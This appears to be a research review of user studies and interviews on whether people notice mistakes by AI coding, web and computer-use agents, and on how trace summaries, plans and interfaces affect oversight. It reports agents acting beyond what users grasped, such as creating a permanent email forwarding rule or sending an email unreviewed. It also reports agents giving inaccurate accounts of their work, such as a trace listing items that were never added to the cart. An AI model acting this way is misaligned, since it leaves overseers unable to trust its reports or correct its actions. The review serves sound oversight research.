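Participants fixed 18 of 35 silent faults in the second round, compared with 10 of 36 in the first. They did extra checking about as often, in about 91% of tasks compared with 92%, but they recognised the fault in 54% of tasks, up from 31%. By the second round they had seen the results of their first three solutions and had more practice. Skill also seemed to help, as the seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of their silent faults and the six beginners 17%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

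### Three dimensions of oversight

The researchers distinguish three dimensions of oversight. Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully people think they have checked the agent's work, which the researchers measured by asking participants to rate their confidence and thoroughness. Behavioural oversight is what people can be seen doing, such as rereading the brief, running the code or questioning the agent. Effective oversight is whether they found the planted fault and dealt with it. A participant in the billing task could run the supplied example three times and hand in the work with full confidence while refunds were still missing. That participant would score high on perceived oversight, show some behavioural oversight, and have no effective oversight.

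In 34 of the 43 tasks where the fault remained (79%), participants rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was only slightly lower when they left a fault in than when they fixed it (4.12 against 4.30 in the first round, and 3.94 against 4.22 in the second). Seeing that some of their earlier solutions had failed did not make their confidence significantly more accurate. In a few of the 34 tasks, participants may have noticed the fault and wrongly thought they had fixed it.

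None of the three dimensions is quite the same as situation awareness. Effective oversight comes closest, but it also requires the skill to repair the faults one finds. Awareness and that skill are easier to separate in the designer's case, because she could know that a forwarding rule is wrong without knowing where to delete it.

### After a visible failure

Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent faults (50%) when the task just before had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when a task with correct code came between the failure and the fault. Several participants said in interviews that a failure had made them check later work more carefully. They may have relaxed again as soon as the agent completed a task correctly.

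The evidence for this is weak. Only six people had a correct task in between, and the researchers call the result suggestive. The difference was barely significant (p = .046), although it remained significant after they adjusted for task difficulty (p = .020). They also report inconsistent counts. Elsewhere they say participants caught 40% of the silent faults that came after a visible failure, which would be 14 of 35, but the counts for the two groups, 12 and 1, add up to 13. If the missing success belongs to the smaller group, its rate doubles to 18%. A visible failure also had no overall benefit, since participants caught 39% of the silent faults that came before one.

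### Time, typing, gaze and heart rate

Planting faults takes work, so another sign that a user is checking properly would be useful. The researchers logged typing and cursor movements, tracked participants' eyes with smart glasses, and measured their heart activity and breathing with a watch.

Time on task was the clearest sign of whether participants had noticed the silent fault. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught it and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. The longer times may be partly a result of catching the fault, since participants then had to fix it and test the code again.

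Participants spent 62% of the time not typing when they fixed the fault, compared with 43% when they didn't. Typing speed, deletions and cursor movements showed no such difference. The researchers suggest that people were reading or thinking during the pauses, but waiting for the agent to finish a repair would look the same in a typing log.

Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were informative only when compared with the same person's ratings on other tasks. The sixteen participants who caught one silent fault and missed the other rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough, on a five-point scale, on the task where they caught the fault. But people who generally rated themselves highly did not spend more time or run more tests than people who gave themselves low ratings. A single rating of 4 from a new user is therefore hard to interpret, but a 3 from someone who usually gives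 5 could be a useful warning.

Eye movements did not consistently distinguish success from failure. Across all participants, people's eyes came to rest on a spot about 147 times a minute in tasks where they fixed the fault and 167 times in tasks where they did not, but the difference was reversed among the sixteen who had one success and one failure. The slower rate may have been a habit of people who tended to find faults, unrelated to the moments when they found them. The heart and breathing measures did not distinguish success from failure either, and drifted downwards over the session as people settled in.

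### Judging code when that is the whole job

Some participants who missed a fault might have missed it even if told to look for one. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) describes an experiment in which looking for faults was the participants' only task. An assertion is a line of code that states a condition and raises an error if the condition is false. Some researchers have proposed that people review an AI's assertions about what a program should do, which are much shorter than the program.

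In the experiment, 86 Python programmers, about two thirds of them professionals, each judged ten assertions generated by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now old. The researchers chose one correct and one incorrect assertion for each of 26 short functions. The mistakes were ones the models had really made, unlike the faults in *Looks Fine to Me*.

Participants accepted 74% of the correct assertions and 51% of the incorrect ones, so they could tell the two apart to some extent but leaned towards accepting both. Their confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 for both correct and incorrect assertions.

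The gap was largest for a function that returns the items two lists share, without duplicates. Ninety-two percent of participants recognised the correct assertion, but only 10% saw that the other was wrong. If the first list contained the number 1 twice, the function would rightly return a single 1, but the wrong assertion would raise an error because it checks for two. In a follow-up, ten other developers thought aloud and often compared each part of an assertion with the function's description. This works well when a requirement is missing altogether, but less well when every requirement seems to be present and the mistake is in how they fit together.

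Explanations did not help overall. Participants did significantly worse when a comment left out one of the assertion's conditions than when the comment was accurate. Yet they were more confident with the incomplete comment than with no comment (4.25 versus 3.99). The designer's agent left her a summary that was incomplete in a similar way.

Kaufman and Murali also report that participants took 123 seconds on average to identify an incorrect assertion and 97 seconds to accept one by mistake. Participants didn't have to repair anything, so noticing a mistake seems to take longer than missing it. Repairs therefore probably don't account for all the extra minutes in *Looks Fine to Me*.

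### Wrong suggestions in code completion

*To Tab or Not to Tab* (Hutchison, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes Clover, a code completion tool that tests students' attention during ordinary programming work. When a student pauses, Clover suggests a single line of code, which the student can accept by pressing Tab. Clover is designed to occasionally suggest a line that doesn't fit what the student is doing. For example, it might suggest `count--`, which subtracts one, when the student needs `count++`, which adds one. A student who accepts the line unchanged fails the attention check.

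The researchers tried Clover with 55 students in a programming course. They did not tell the students about the wrong suggestions beforehand, since a warning would have spoiled the test, and their university's ethics board approved the deception. Students who accepted a larger share of all suggestions with the Tab key failed more of the checks (correlation 0.73). Those who looked at suggestions for longer before acting tended to fail fewer, though the correlation was weak (−0.26). Failing the checks was hardly related to how well the finished program worked (−0.17).

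The correlation of 0.73 is less impressive than it looks, because failing a check means accepting a suggestion. A student who pressed Tab every time would fail every check. Passing is also weak evidence of attention, because students could pass by ignoring suggestions, and they ignored an average of 36 each while accepting about 18 unchanged. Hutchison and colleagues conclude that no single measure reliably captures whether students engage critically with suggestions. A better score would compare how often each student accepted wrong lines with how often they accepted good ones.

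Attention checks are small enough to repeat, which is an advantage over the faults in *Looks Fine to Me*. A tool can insert a dozen during an hour's work and track how one person's attention changes. But a single wrong line at the cursor is very different from an agent's forty actions, most of which the user never sees individually.

### Planted faults and real ones

People may respond differently to planted faults than to an AI's own mistakes. *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026) analyses 2,636 sessions in which beginners solved programming problems with an AI assistant. Some faults were the assistant's own, and others were planted "near-misses", code that ran but was slightly wrong. Students more often inspected and repaired the code after a planted fault, and more often clarified their request after a natural one. Near-misses may therefore be a good test of whether someone reads the code,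 but a poorer test of whether they notice that the AI has misunderstood the request. The designer's forwarding rule, for example, worked perfectly but came from such a misunderstanding.

In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026), 385 participants decided whether to accept a suggested code change. They accepted incorrect suggestions more often when the code was complex, but labeling the suggestion as AI or human work had no detectable effect. The functions in *Looks Fine to Me* were short, so people might miss more faults in a large project.

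Faults are also much more common in these experiments than most users would expect in daily life. Four of the six tasks in *Looks Fine to Me* had one. People tend to miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) confirmed this with images of blood cells in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*. Students missed 51% of the cancerous cells when only one image in ten showed one, a higher share than when half of the images did. If the same holds for agents, users will miss a larger share of faults as agents get better, though there will be fewer faults.

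Epping and colleagues also found that test items can change how people judge other items. In a second experiment, 290 people on an online platform sorted images and got feedback on a third of them. Cancerous cells appeared in a fifth of the images without feedback, and in either a fifth or half of the images with feedback. When the share was half, people missed fewer cancerous cells in both groups of images. Planting many faults may likewise make users more watchful than usual. One participant in *Looks Fine to Me* checked more thoroughly after failing a task in the first round, saying the failure had suggested there "might be a trap".

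In real projects, reviewers may become less watchful over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) follows 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes proposed by AI agents, and reports that their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points as they gained experience. Because no faults were planted, the number of mistaken approvals is unknown.

### What a missed fault leaves open

Suppose two participants hand in the billing program with refunds still missing. One never checked how the code treats refunds and assumes that it subtracts them. The other read the code, saw that it skips refunds, and thought the brief asked for that. The experiment records the same result for both, even though the second participant knew what the agent had done and was mistaken only about what the brief required.

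A researcher can tell the two participants apart by asking, before revealing the fault, "What does the program do when a member gets a refund?" The first would say that the program subtracts the refund, and the second that the program ignores it. A clearer account of the agent's work might have corrected the first participant's belief, but the second already understood the code and needed a clearer statement of the requirement. Similarly, the designer might not know which cartridges the agent ordered, or she might know the model number but wrongly believe that the cartridges fit her printer.

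People may also notice that something could be wrong and decide not to pursue it. One participant in *Looks Fine to Me* said the tasks felt low-stakes and did not seem to deserve more effort. That may be sensible in a laboratory, where no customer will be billed incorrectly, but it makes the detection rate a poor guide to what the same person would do if a fault could affect a real customer's money.

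A repaired fault doesn't prove that the participant knew about it. A participant could ask the agent to "handle edge cases", and the agent could correct the refund calculation without the participant learning that it had been wrong. A participant who does find the missing refunds has shown knowledge of only one line of the program. To find out whether they also know how it treats cancelled charges, a researcher would have to plant another fault or ask them.

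## Whether users notice errors by web, computer-use and email agents

To tell whether an agent compared ticket prices or answered an email correctly, users have to check the result against the websites the agent visited, the messages it read and what they wanted, which they may not have decided in advance. They usually can't test the result by running it, as a programmer can with code. Most research on whether people notice errors in this kind of work has used mistakes that agents really made, not planted ones.

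### Checking three tasks at once

The studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* used Magentic-UI, a computer-use agent from Microsoft Research. Users can edit its plan before it starts, read a trace of each step, look through screenshots and watch the browser live. In the first study, 12 employees of a large technology company gave it three tasks to do at the same time. The tasks were to put a Hawaiian pizza from a particular restaurant in an online cart, list all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site, and work out how much a family of four would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets for four visits.

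The person and the agent together got the wrong result in 1 of 9 attempts at the pizza task, 5 of 10 at the recipe task and 10 of 12 at the aquarium task, excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical errors. A wrong result means the agent made a mistake that nobody corrected, though the participant may still have noticed it. In six of the aquarium attempts, for example, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Three of those six participants noticed, but none of the three reached the correct answer.

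The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, although residents pay a different price. Only two participants noticed this assumption. Magentic-UI had asked one of them about it, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment.

In the one wrong pizza order, the participant had decided to add garlic puffs and fries. The trace listed three items as added to the cart, but the cart contained only two. The participant read the trace, as a careful user is supposed to, and believed it. In the designer's case, the words "toner ordered" would look just as convincing if the order had failed.

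Eight of the 12 participants either focused on the final result or looked further only when something in it seemed wrong. A user who does either is unlikely to notice an estimated price that looks plausible. Others had doubts but didn't follow them up. One saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website and said, "I'm just gonna trust it." Another noticed that the agent had found only five of six tuna recipes and thought that was "probably good enough."

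Eight participants also said they would like to leave the agent working and come back later, as the designer did. But they found the trace long and repetitive, and one expected to have trouble reviewing work that they hadn't checked immediately.

### Three ways to summarise an agent's work

For the second study, the researchers designed three shorter summaries by hand. The Flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. The Citation design explained the answer in a short text, with underlined phrases that opened the relevant screenshots. The Specification had a checklist of the task's requirements and a list of assumptions the agent had made, for example that a family buying museum passes did not want to bring guests.

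Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, imagined returning to a finished task and judged whether the agent's answer was correct. They could also choose "insufficient information", which the researchers counted as correct for some questions. Each design had its own three questions, two of which the agent had answered wrongly.

| Summary | Right judgments when the agent was wrong | Right judgments when the agent was correct | Average time per question |
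|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

The Specification did best, but this is weak evidence that it is the best design. Its questions may have been easier, and the gap between 39% and 65% is six judgments out of 23. People using it also spent over two minutes longer on each question and consulted the original trace more often, so the checklist may have helped mainly because it led them to recheck the details.

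The Flowchart, which focused most on the process, may have encouraged people to accept an answer because the steps looked reasonable. Supporting evidence could also mislead them. One participant accepted a wrong answer because "it shows supporting evidence for all the criteria that I can think of." When a claim had more than one screenshot, several participants didn't open them all. Participants also wanted to know what the agent had looked for and failed to find, which a record of completed steps can easily omit.

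All three summaries had the same weakness as the pizza trace. If the agent's trace wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the researchers ticked it off on the checklist. An automatic summary based on the trace would probably do the same. A tick therefore meant only that the agent had reported meeting the requirement, though participants might have assumed that it had actually done so.

### Faster checking without fewer missed errors

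The third study compared the ordinary trace with a new interface that linked the requirements and assumptions to the relevant steps and screenshots. Twelve new participants from a large technology company each judged four answers with the ordinary trace and four with the new interface. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants could use the web freely and had about five minutes per answer. The agent ran on GPT-5, which is less capable than newer models.

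The researchers reported their results as Hedges' *g*, which expresses a difference in units of standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. With the new interface, participants who correctly identified a wrong answer did so faster (*g* = −0.65). Overall accuracy hardly changed (*g* = 0.18), but when participants missed an error, they were more confident in their mistaken judgment (*g* = 0.85).

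| | Ordinary trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a correct answer, out of 7 | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer, out of 7 | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The counts in the first two rows are derived from the paper's percentages and average ratings. Participants caught no more errors with the new interface than with the ordinary trace. Accuracy rose from 73% to 77% only because they never rejected a correct answer with the new interface, which they had done twice with the ordinary trace.

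The change in confidence is more worrying. With the ordinary trace, people were noticeably less sure when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a correct one, so low confidence was a useful warning. With the new interface, they were about equally sure in both cases. The researchers suspect that the green ticks next to the requirements were partly responsible. Anyone who uses confidence ratings to find gaps in users' knowledge would have to check, after each change to the display, that the ratings still reveal those gaps.

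With only 12 participants, these results are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the faster error-finding runs from −1.54 to 0.12, which includes zero. The interval for confidence in missed errors barely excludes zero (0.01 to 1.88), and the one for accuracy (−0.52 to 0.94) is consistent with either an improvement or a decline. Many participants also redid the task themselves in the browser, which would have reduced any difference between the interfaces. Several said they wouldn't make that effort in everyday life, so users may well miss more errors outside the study.

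### Approving a plan before the agent starts

Users can check an agent's answer about ticket prices after it finishes, but checking a message after the agent has sent it is too late to prevent an error. One alternative is to involve users before and during the work. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people and six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight and making a credit card payment. In a simulated environment, the agent wrote a plan and then carried it out step by step, and the study examined how involving users at each stage affected their trust and the results.

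Involvement helped users fix flawed plans and mistakes in carrying them out, and results improved, although users made the plan worse in some tasks. But users' trust still did not match whether the outcome was right. He et al. think plausible plans may have misled people into trusting the agent when it was wrong. Involvement also took a lot of mental effort and made users less confident in their decisions, whereas confidence rose with Microsoft's new interface. People did not get better at telling when the agent was wrong in either case.

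In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 48 people use agents on live websites under four oversight strategies, which differed in how they divided the work between user and agent and in how closely the user had to follow it. They measured separately how often the agent did something problematic and how often the user stepped in when it did, two effects that a single success rate would combine.

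Agents took problematic actions less often under the plan-based strategies, but those strategies did not improve users' ability to stop such an action, once it was visible, to the same extent. A company that counted only bad outcomes could conclude that planning had made its users more watchful, when most of the benefit came from agents taking fewer problematic actions.

Planning also can't cover choices nobody foresees. The designer could have crossed out "create a forwarding rule" if she had seen it in a plan at one o'clock, but the agent may have decided to create the rule only after reading several invoices. The Microsoft researchers observed that many of their agent's assumptions arose this way, at points nobody could have predicted during planning.

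Participants' comments to Chen and colleagues suggest why they let visible problems pass. Whether they intervened depended partly on the controls they had, but also on whether they could recognise a risky moment as one that needed their judgment. A user with a stop button may see an agent tick a consent box and let it continue because the action looks like any other click. In Endsley's terms, that user has level 1 awareness of the action without level 2. A record of what was on the screen, or even of where the user was looking, would not show whether the user had level 2 awareness.

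### Watching an agent on manipulative websites

Dark patterns are designs that push people into choices they might not otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked consent box. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built 16 websites with one dark pattern each to test whether a human supervisor protects an agent from them. Twenty-two people each did eight tasks themselves and supervised OpenAI's Operator on the other eight. The researchers did not tell participants that the study was about dark patterns.

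The participants supervised a recording of Operator at work, not a live agent. They could pause the video, and letting it continue counted as approval. If they objected to what Operator was doing, they could skip the rest of the task.

Tang and colleagues write that supervision helped in 14 of the 16 tasks, but their results table shows a benefit in only ten. In those ten, people avoided the dark pattern more often when supervising an agent than when working alone. In four tasks everyone avoided it either way, and in the other two tasks, they avoided it less often when supervising. Averaged over all 16 tasks, people avoided the dark pattern 72% of the time when working alone and 85% of the time when supervising. Only about 11 people did each task in each way, so one person's choice could change a task's result by about nine percentage points.

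Much of the improvement probably came from Operator itself. In an earlier part of the study, it worked without a supervisor and avoided 11 of the 16 dark patterns. On the other five, it stopped to ask for confirmation. A supervisor who just let the agent continue would have looked successful on most of the tasks, so those five are a better test of supervision.

Supervisors did well on two of the five, avoiding pre-selected settings 80% of the time and confusingly worded questions 82% of the time, compared with 33% and 45% for people working alone. They did worse when a site demanded unnecessary communication or disclosure (50%) or disguised relevant information (33%), but still better than people working alone. When a site made an optional registration look required, 25% of supervisors avoided it, compared with 40% of people working alone.

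Supervisors who avoided a dark pattern had not necessarily recognised it. They often ended a task because the agent had done something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions. When asked directly, participants said they had noticed no dark pattern in 66% of the tasks they supervised, compared with 59% of those they did themselves. The difference is small, but it means that participants reported noticing dark patterns less often when supervising, even though they avoided them more often.

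Participants' comments help explain how supervision could make people both safer and less aware. Several attended only to what the agent was doing and ignored the rest of the page, which psychologists call attentional tunnelling. One said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones." Another accepted the agent's choice of bin bags, but after going back to the website thought the bags might be too small and said they would not have chosen them. Thirteen of the 22 participants said they had to guess the agent's reasons, which left them less attention for the website.

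A fuller trace might not have solved this. In the part of the study without supervisors, two other agents, running on Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek V3, noticed that a box for sharing personal information was already ticked. One reasoned that it therefore didn't need to do anything. A user who read that reasoning would have learned that the box was ticked, but the agent presented this as a reason not to act.

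### Messages that revealed too much

An earlier experiment tested whether people notice when an agent's message reveals something private. In *Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI*, Zhang, Guo and Li (2024) gave each of 300 people in the United States one of six situations and asked them to write a message as they normally would. One situation was updating colleagues on their lives over Slack, and another was answering their mother's question about work. Participants then saw an agent's message for the same situation. The agent's Slack update revealed the sender's financial hardship, and its reply to the mother revealed confidential business information. Participants said whether they preferred their own message or the agent's, or thought both were good.

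The researchers did not mention privacy until participants had chosen. They then listed the sensitive details in the agent's message, explained whom those details could affect, and asked how harmful it would be to reveal each one. Using each person's own ratings is a strength of the study, because people disagreed widely about what was harmful.

On average, participants' own drafts revealed 15.7% of the details that they later rated as harmful. For the agent messages they accepted, Zhang and colleagues report 55.0%, counting "both are good" as acceptance. The figure is 38.4% when counting only people who preferred the agent's message. The researchers chose cases in which the agent had revealed every sensitive detail on their list, so these percentages don't show how often agents reveal secrets. The messages also came from models that are long out of date, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

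The researchers sorted all but four of the participants into six groups.

| Share of participants | Message they accepted | Saw harm once told about the details | What mainly guided their choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28.3% | Their own | Yes | Privacy |
| 12.7% | Their own | Yes | Sounding like themselves |
| 7.3% | Their own | No | Sounding like themselves |
| 21.3% | The agent's, or both | Yes | The usefulness of the agent's message |
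| 19.3% | The agent's, or both | No | The usefulness of the agent's message |
| 9.7% | Varied | Yes, but had revealed the same details themselves | Varied, rarely privacy |

The groups that rejected the agent's message made up 48.3% of participants, but only the first group (28.3%) rejected it because of what it revealed. The other two groups preferred their own writing style and avoided the disclosure by chance. If a newer agent imitated their style well, they might accept its message even if it revealed secrets.

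The 55.0% figure also seems too high, given the sizes of these groups. By the researchers' definition, someone who rated nothing as harmful can't have made a harmful disclosure, which rules out 80 people in the third and fifth groups. Another 71 people, in the first group, kept their own drafts, which contained nothing they considered harmful. That leaves at most 149 people whose accepted message could have contained a harmful disclosure, but the researchers counted 181. They seem to have included the 58 people who accepted the agent's message and saw no harm in it. Without them, the rate would be about 35%, still more than twice the 15.7% in people's own drafts.

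Users of a real agent might notice less than these participants did. Zhang and colleagues point out that writing a message first made participants think about what to include, and a person who delegates the whole reply skips that step.

### Not seeing, not understanding and not minding

A user may let an agent's mistake pass because they didn't see it, didn't understand it or didn't mind it. A count of uncorrected mistakes does not distinguish between these reasons, and neither does the definition of effective oversight in *Looks Fine to Me*.

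Three of the six people whose agent estimated the price of a child's aquarium ticket did not notice that the price was an estimate. The participant with the missing pizza side dish did not notice the error either. They had looked at the trace but did not learn what was actually in the cart.

Users can also see the relevant fact but fail to understand it. In the dark-patterns experiment, one participant working alone saw an optional registration form and assumed it was required, since some websites require an account before people can post. Making the form larger or brighter would not have helped, because the participant had already seen it and needed to know that they could skip it.

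The participant who accepted five tuna recipes out of six had noticed and understood the omission. The result was good enough for this participant, though someone who wanted every recipe would call it wrong. There was no gap in awareness here, and a warning about the sixth recipe would only have been a nuisance.

The designer's forwarding rule could have stayed in place for any of these reasons. She may never have noticed the words "invoices taken care of". She may have read them and assumed that the agent had dealt with only today's invoices. Or she may know that the rule is permanent and be glad of it, because she forwards every invoice to her accountant anyway. Her mail settings would look the same in each case.

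Users who don't understand what an agent's message reveals can appear not to care. In the privacy study, the 64 people in the fourth group seemed content with the agent's message until the researchers explained what it revealed and to whom. They then rated some of it as harmful. Some may have skipped the sensitive sentence, and others may have read it without thinking about who would receive it. Asking them before the explanation what the recipient would learn about the sender could have distinguished these two possibilities.

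The 58 people in the fifth group still saw no harm after the explanation, so there is much better evidence that they didn't mind. The message may still have been unacceptable, because some of the secrets were about other people. One situation involved a therapist's post about a patient's recovery, and another involved a job candidate's traumatic experience.

People may also claim not to mind to avoid admitting that they missed something. The participant with the five recipes pointed out the missing one without prompting, which makes the claim believable. If the designer says she is happy with the rule only after a researcher shows it to her, she may have already known about it or may have just found out.

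## What interviews and usage records show about everyday use

People who use an agent for their own work decide how closely to check it and usually have other things to do, whereas participants in an experiment have set aside an hour to work with the agent and know that a researcher will look at the results. Researchers have studied everyday users' habits by interviewing them and analysing records of what they approve, stop or take over. People who are new to agents have no habits yet, so researchers have had to give them tasks and watch.

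### When developers look

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) is based on interviews in July and August 2025 with 17 people who build software. Twelve used agents every day, and twelve worked for Microsoft, the researchers' employer. The researchers asked participants what they did before, during and after an agent's work, and identified four forms of oversight.

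*A priori control* means setting limits before handing the agent a task. One developer keeps a list of things the agent must never delete, while another uses the default settings. *Co-planning* means drafting a plan with the agent and splitting the work into small pieces. *Real-time monitoring* means following the agent as it works and stopping it if necessary. *Post hoc review* means checking and correcting the result.

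The developers talked most about reviewing an agent's work afterward and rarely monitored it in real time. Most never made a point of reading its reasoning while it worked. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that this was because the tasks were small. One developer said that tasks usually took between a few dozen seconds and a minute, so it is hard to say what the same people would do during a four-hour task like the designer's.

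Some developers watched for indirect signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run, instead of following the agent's steps. A long run can reveal that an agent is stuck or has lost track of the task, but watching for one won't catch an agent that quickly does the wrong thing.

How closely developers reviewed an agent's code depended on what it was for. One developer reads and approves every line of serious work, because colleagues make decisions in meetings that rely on that developer knowing exactly how the code works. Another is happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype. Review also takes more effort than it might seem, because an agent asked to fix a fault may change other parts of the code too, and the developer then has to review everything again. One developer with over ten years' experience spent "quite a bit of time" understanding an agent's code to make a change as small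 as a font size.

### What they check instead

The developers had several ways to avoid reading everything. One was to treat the agent's plan as a record of its work. A developer who did this said, "I don't care what it does in between." But a plan leaves out anything the agent decided later, which may include the designer's forwarding rule.

Many developers relied on tests, which are quicker to review than code. But this catches only the faults that the tests detect, and the silent faults in *Looks Fine to Me* all passed the automated checks. Others skimmed. One developer compared the agent's closing summary with the reasons it had given along the way, and was satisfied if they matched. Both came from the agent, so they could match and still be wrong about the code.

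Developers also tended to trust agents most in the areas they knew least about. One had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and finding that "they looked legit." Another gave two agents the same prompt and felt more confident if the results were similar, although two agents can make the same mistake.

Dhanorkar and colleagues describe these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, not laziness. That seems fair, since nobody could read everything and still save time by delegating. But they did not compare what the developers believed with what their agents had done, so they can't say how often each shortcut leads to a false belief.

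### An average from one fly

Checking an agent's steps can reveal a mistake that isn't visible in the result. Samir Passi, one of the interview study's researchers, also observed a computational biology laboratory with Ranjit Singh. The scientists there were testing how well agents do ordinary laboratory work, so they examined the results more thoroughly than most users would.

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes a task involving videos of fruit flies near a small light. The agent had to work out each fly's average speed with the light on and with it off, then average those figures across the group. Its answer fell within the permitted margin of error, and the scientists at first believed it had succeeded. When they checked its steps, they found that it had used one fly to represent all the others, and that fly's speeds happened to be close to the group's average.

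Before the review, the scientists had an acceptable average but were wrong about how many flies it was based on. This mattered because the same shortcut could easily produce a wrong average with a different group of flies.

Passi and Singh argue that effective oversight has four components: *knowledge* of what the system can and can't do, *observation* of what it is doing, *control* over how it works, and *intervention* in time to deal with a failure. They think intervention depends on the other three, and say that the makers of the agents they observed put most of their effort into intervention and sometimes control. The designer's permission request, for example, gave her a chance to intervene, but she didn't know that the rule would be permanent and couldn't see which messages it would forward.

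Knowledge and observation overlap with situation awareness, while control and intervention concern what a user can do about a problem.

More information doesn't necessarily improve observation. Passi and Singh cite a test in which a system of five agents had to work out which two of the US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read at an ordinary speed.

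### What newcomers think an agent can do

*Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (Shome, Krishnan and Das, 2025) reports a study in which 31 people who had never used an agent tried OpenAI's Operator or Manus, another general-purpose agent. Each participant thought aloud while doing two of three tasks: planning a holiday, making slides for a talk, and deciding how to spend $2,000 on their own development.

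Some participants expected too little of the agent. One thought they would have to supply the material for the slides, but the agent did the research itself. Others assumed they had to give instructions one step at a time, so they typed only the first step, which the agent treated as the whole task.

Others expected abilities the agent didn't have. One participant assumed that Operator could make slides by itself. It needed Google Slides, so it asked them to take over the browser and sign in, and they thought it was asking them to make the slides. One user complained that the takeover feature was "throwing the job back at me."

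Participants could also be wrong about whether the agent was still working. Fourteen of the 31 encountered at least one technical error, and many users of Operator did not notice when it failed, because it usually froze without an error message. They blamed the website, their computer's security settings or themselves. Some participants ignored the activity log, and some who tried to read it couldn't keep up or didn't understand entries such as "clicking element". Average usability ratings were still good or excellent for most combinations of task and agent, so high ratings may not mean that users understand what the agent is doing.

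Knowing about computers doesn't prevent such surprises. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students do five tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own machine. The students knew chatbots well but had little experience of delegating to agents. In one task, OpenClaw had to write and send an email to a professor. It sent the email without showing it to the student first, and all 20 named the missing confirmation step as the riskiest part of the task. One student thought OpenClaw should have stopped for a review even though they had told it to send the email.

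Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction "delegation regret". The user accepts that the agent did the work competently but regrets that it acted without explicit permission. The students' wish for approval before an action averaged 4.65 out of 5 for the email and 2.85 or less for the other tasks.

In the schedule task, OpenClaw drew up a two-day schedule and also saved it as a file. Eight students wrote that the saved file had surprised them. The researchers count this as delegation regret too, but their definition requires that the user understand what the agent did. These students had a gap in their awareness, at least until they found the file.

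It is unclear whether the other twelve expected the file or never noticed it. The students rated how well they had understood in advance what the agent would do, and the average for this task was 3.75 out of 5, but nobody asked them a factual question about what the agent had done.

### Who steps in, and when

Usage records show what people did without relying on what they remember or choose to mention. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues, 2026) presents CowCorpus, a collection of 400 sessions in which people used a web agent and could pause it or take over at any time. Twenty people each did ten tasks set by the researchers and ten of their own choice.

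The researchers measured how often each person stepped in, how late in the task they did so, how much of the work they then did, and whether they handed control back. A clustering program used these measures to sort the 20 people into four groups.

| Pattern | How often they stepped in | When | Whether they handed control back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | Seldom | Usually late | Seldom; they often finished the task themselves |
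| Hands-on | Often | Fairly late | Some of the time |
| Hands-off | Very seldom | No typical time reported | No typical pattern reported |
| Collaborative | Selectively | Earlier | Usually |

The researchers set the program to find four groups, so each group averaged only five people. Other users may not fit the same patterns.

On average, people took 1.6 of the 8.7 steps in the set tasks and 0.9 of the 7.0 steps in the tasks they chose. But the paper also gives a total of 1,476 human steps, which would be about 3.7 per session, roughly three times as many as these averages imply. Because the figures conflict, the share of the work that people did themselves is uncertain.

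People said they stepped in when the agent clicked the wrong thing, got stuck in a loop or couldn't handle a complicated page. Some also discovered what they wanted only by watching. For example, they might ask for toothpaste without naming a brand, then realise they had a preference when they saw what the agent was choosing. A user who leaves the room can't correct such a choice before it takes effect.

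The hands-off group is the hardest to interpret because the records contain their clicks but not what they read or understood. These people may have followed every page and seen nothing to correct, or they may have been reading their messages.

### Automatic approval and interruptions

Companies that make agents have records of far more sessions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzes how people supervise Claude Code. At the time, Claude Code required approval before each action unless the user changed the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions had every action approved automatically in about 20% of their sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

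Experienced users also interrupted the agent more. People with around ten sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in about 9%. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which newer users approve each action and experienced ones let the agent run and step in when something needs correcting. The company takes the increase as a sign of "some form of active monitoring."

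Experienced users may well be watching, but other factors could explain at least part of the increase. A user who approves each action can stop the agent by refusing a request, while a user with automatic approval has to interrupt it. The same attention would therefore produce more interruptions after a user switched to automatic approval. The most experienced users are also unusual. The analysis included only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by early 2026 was averaging around five a day.

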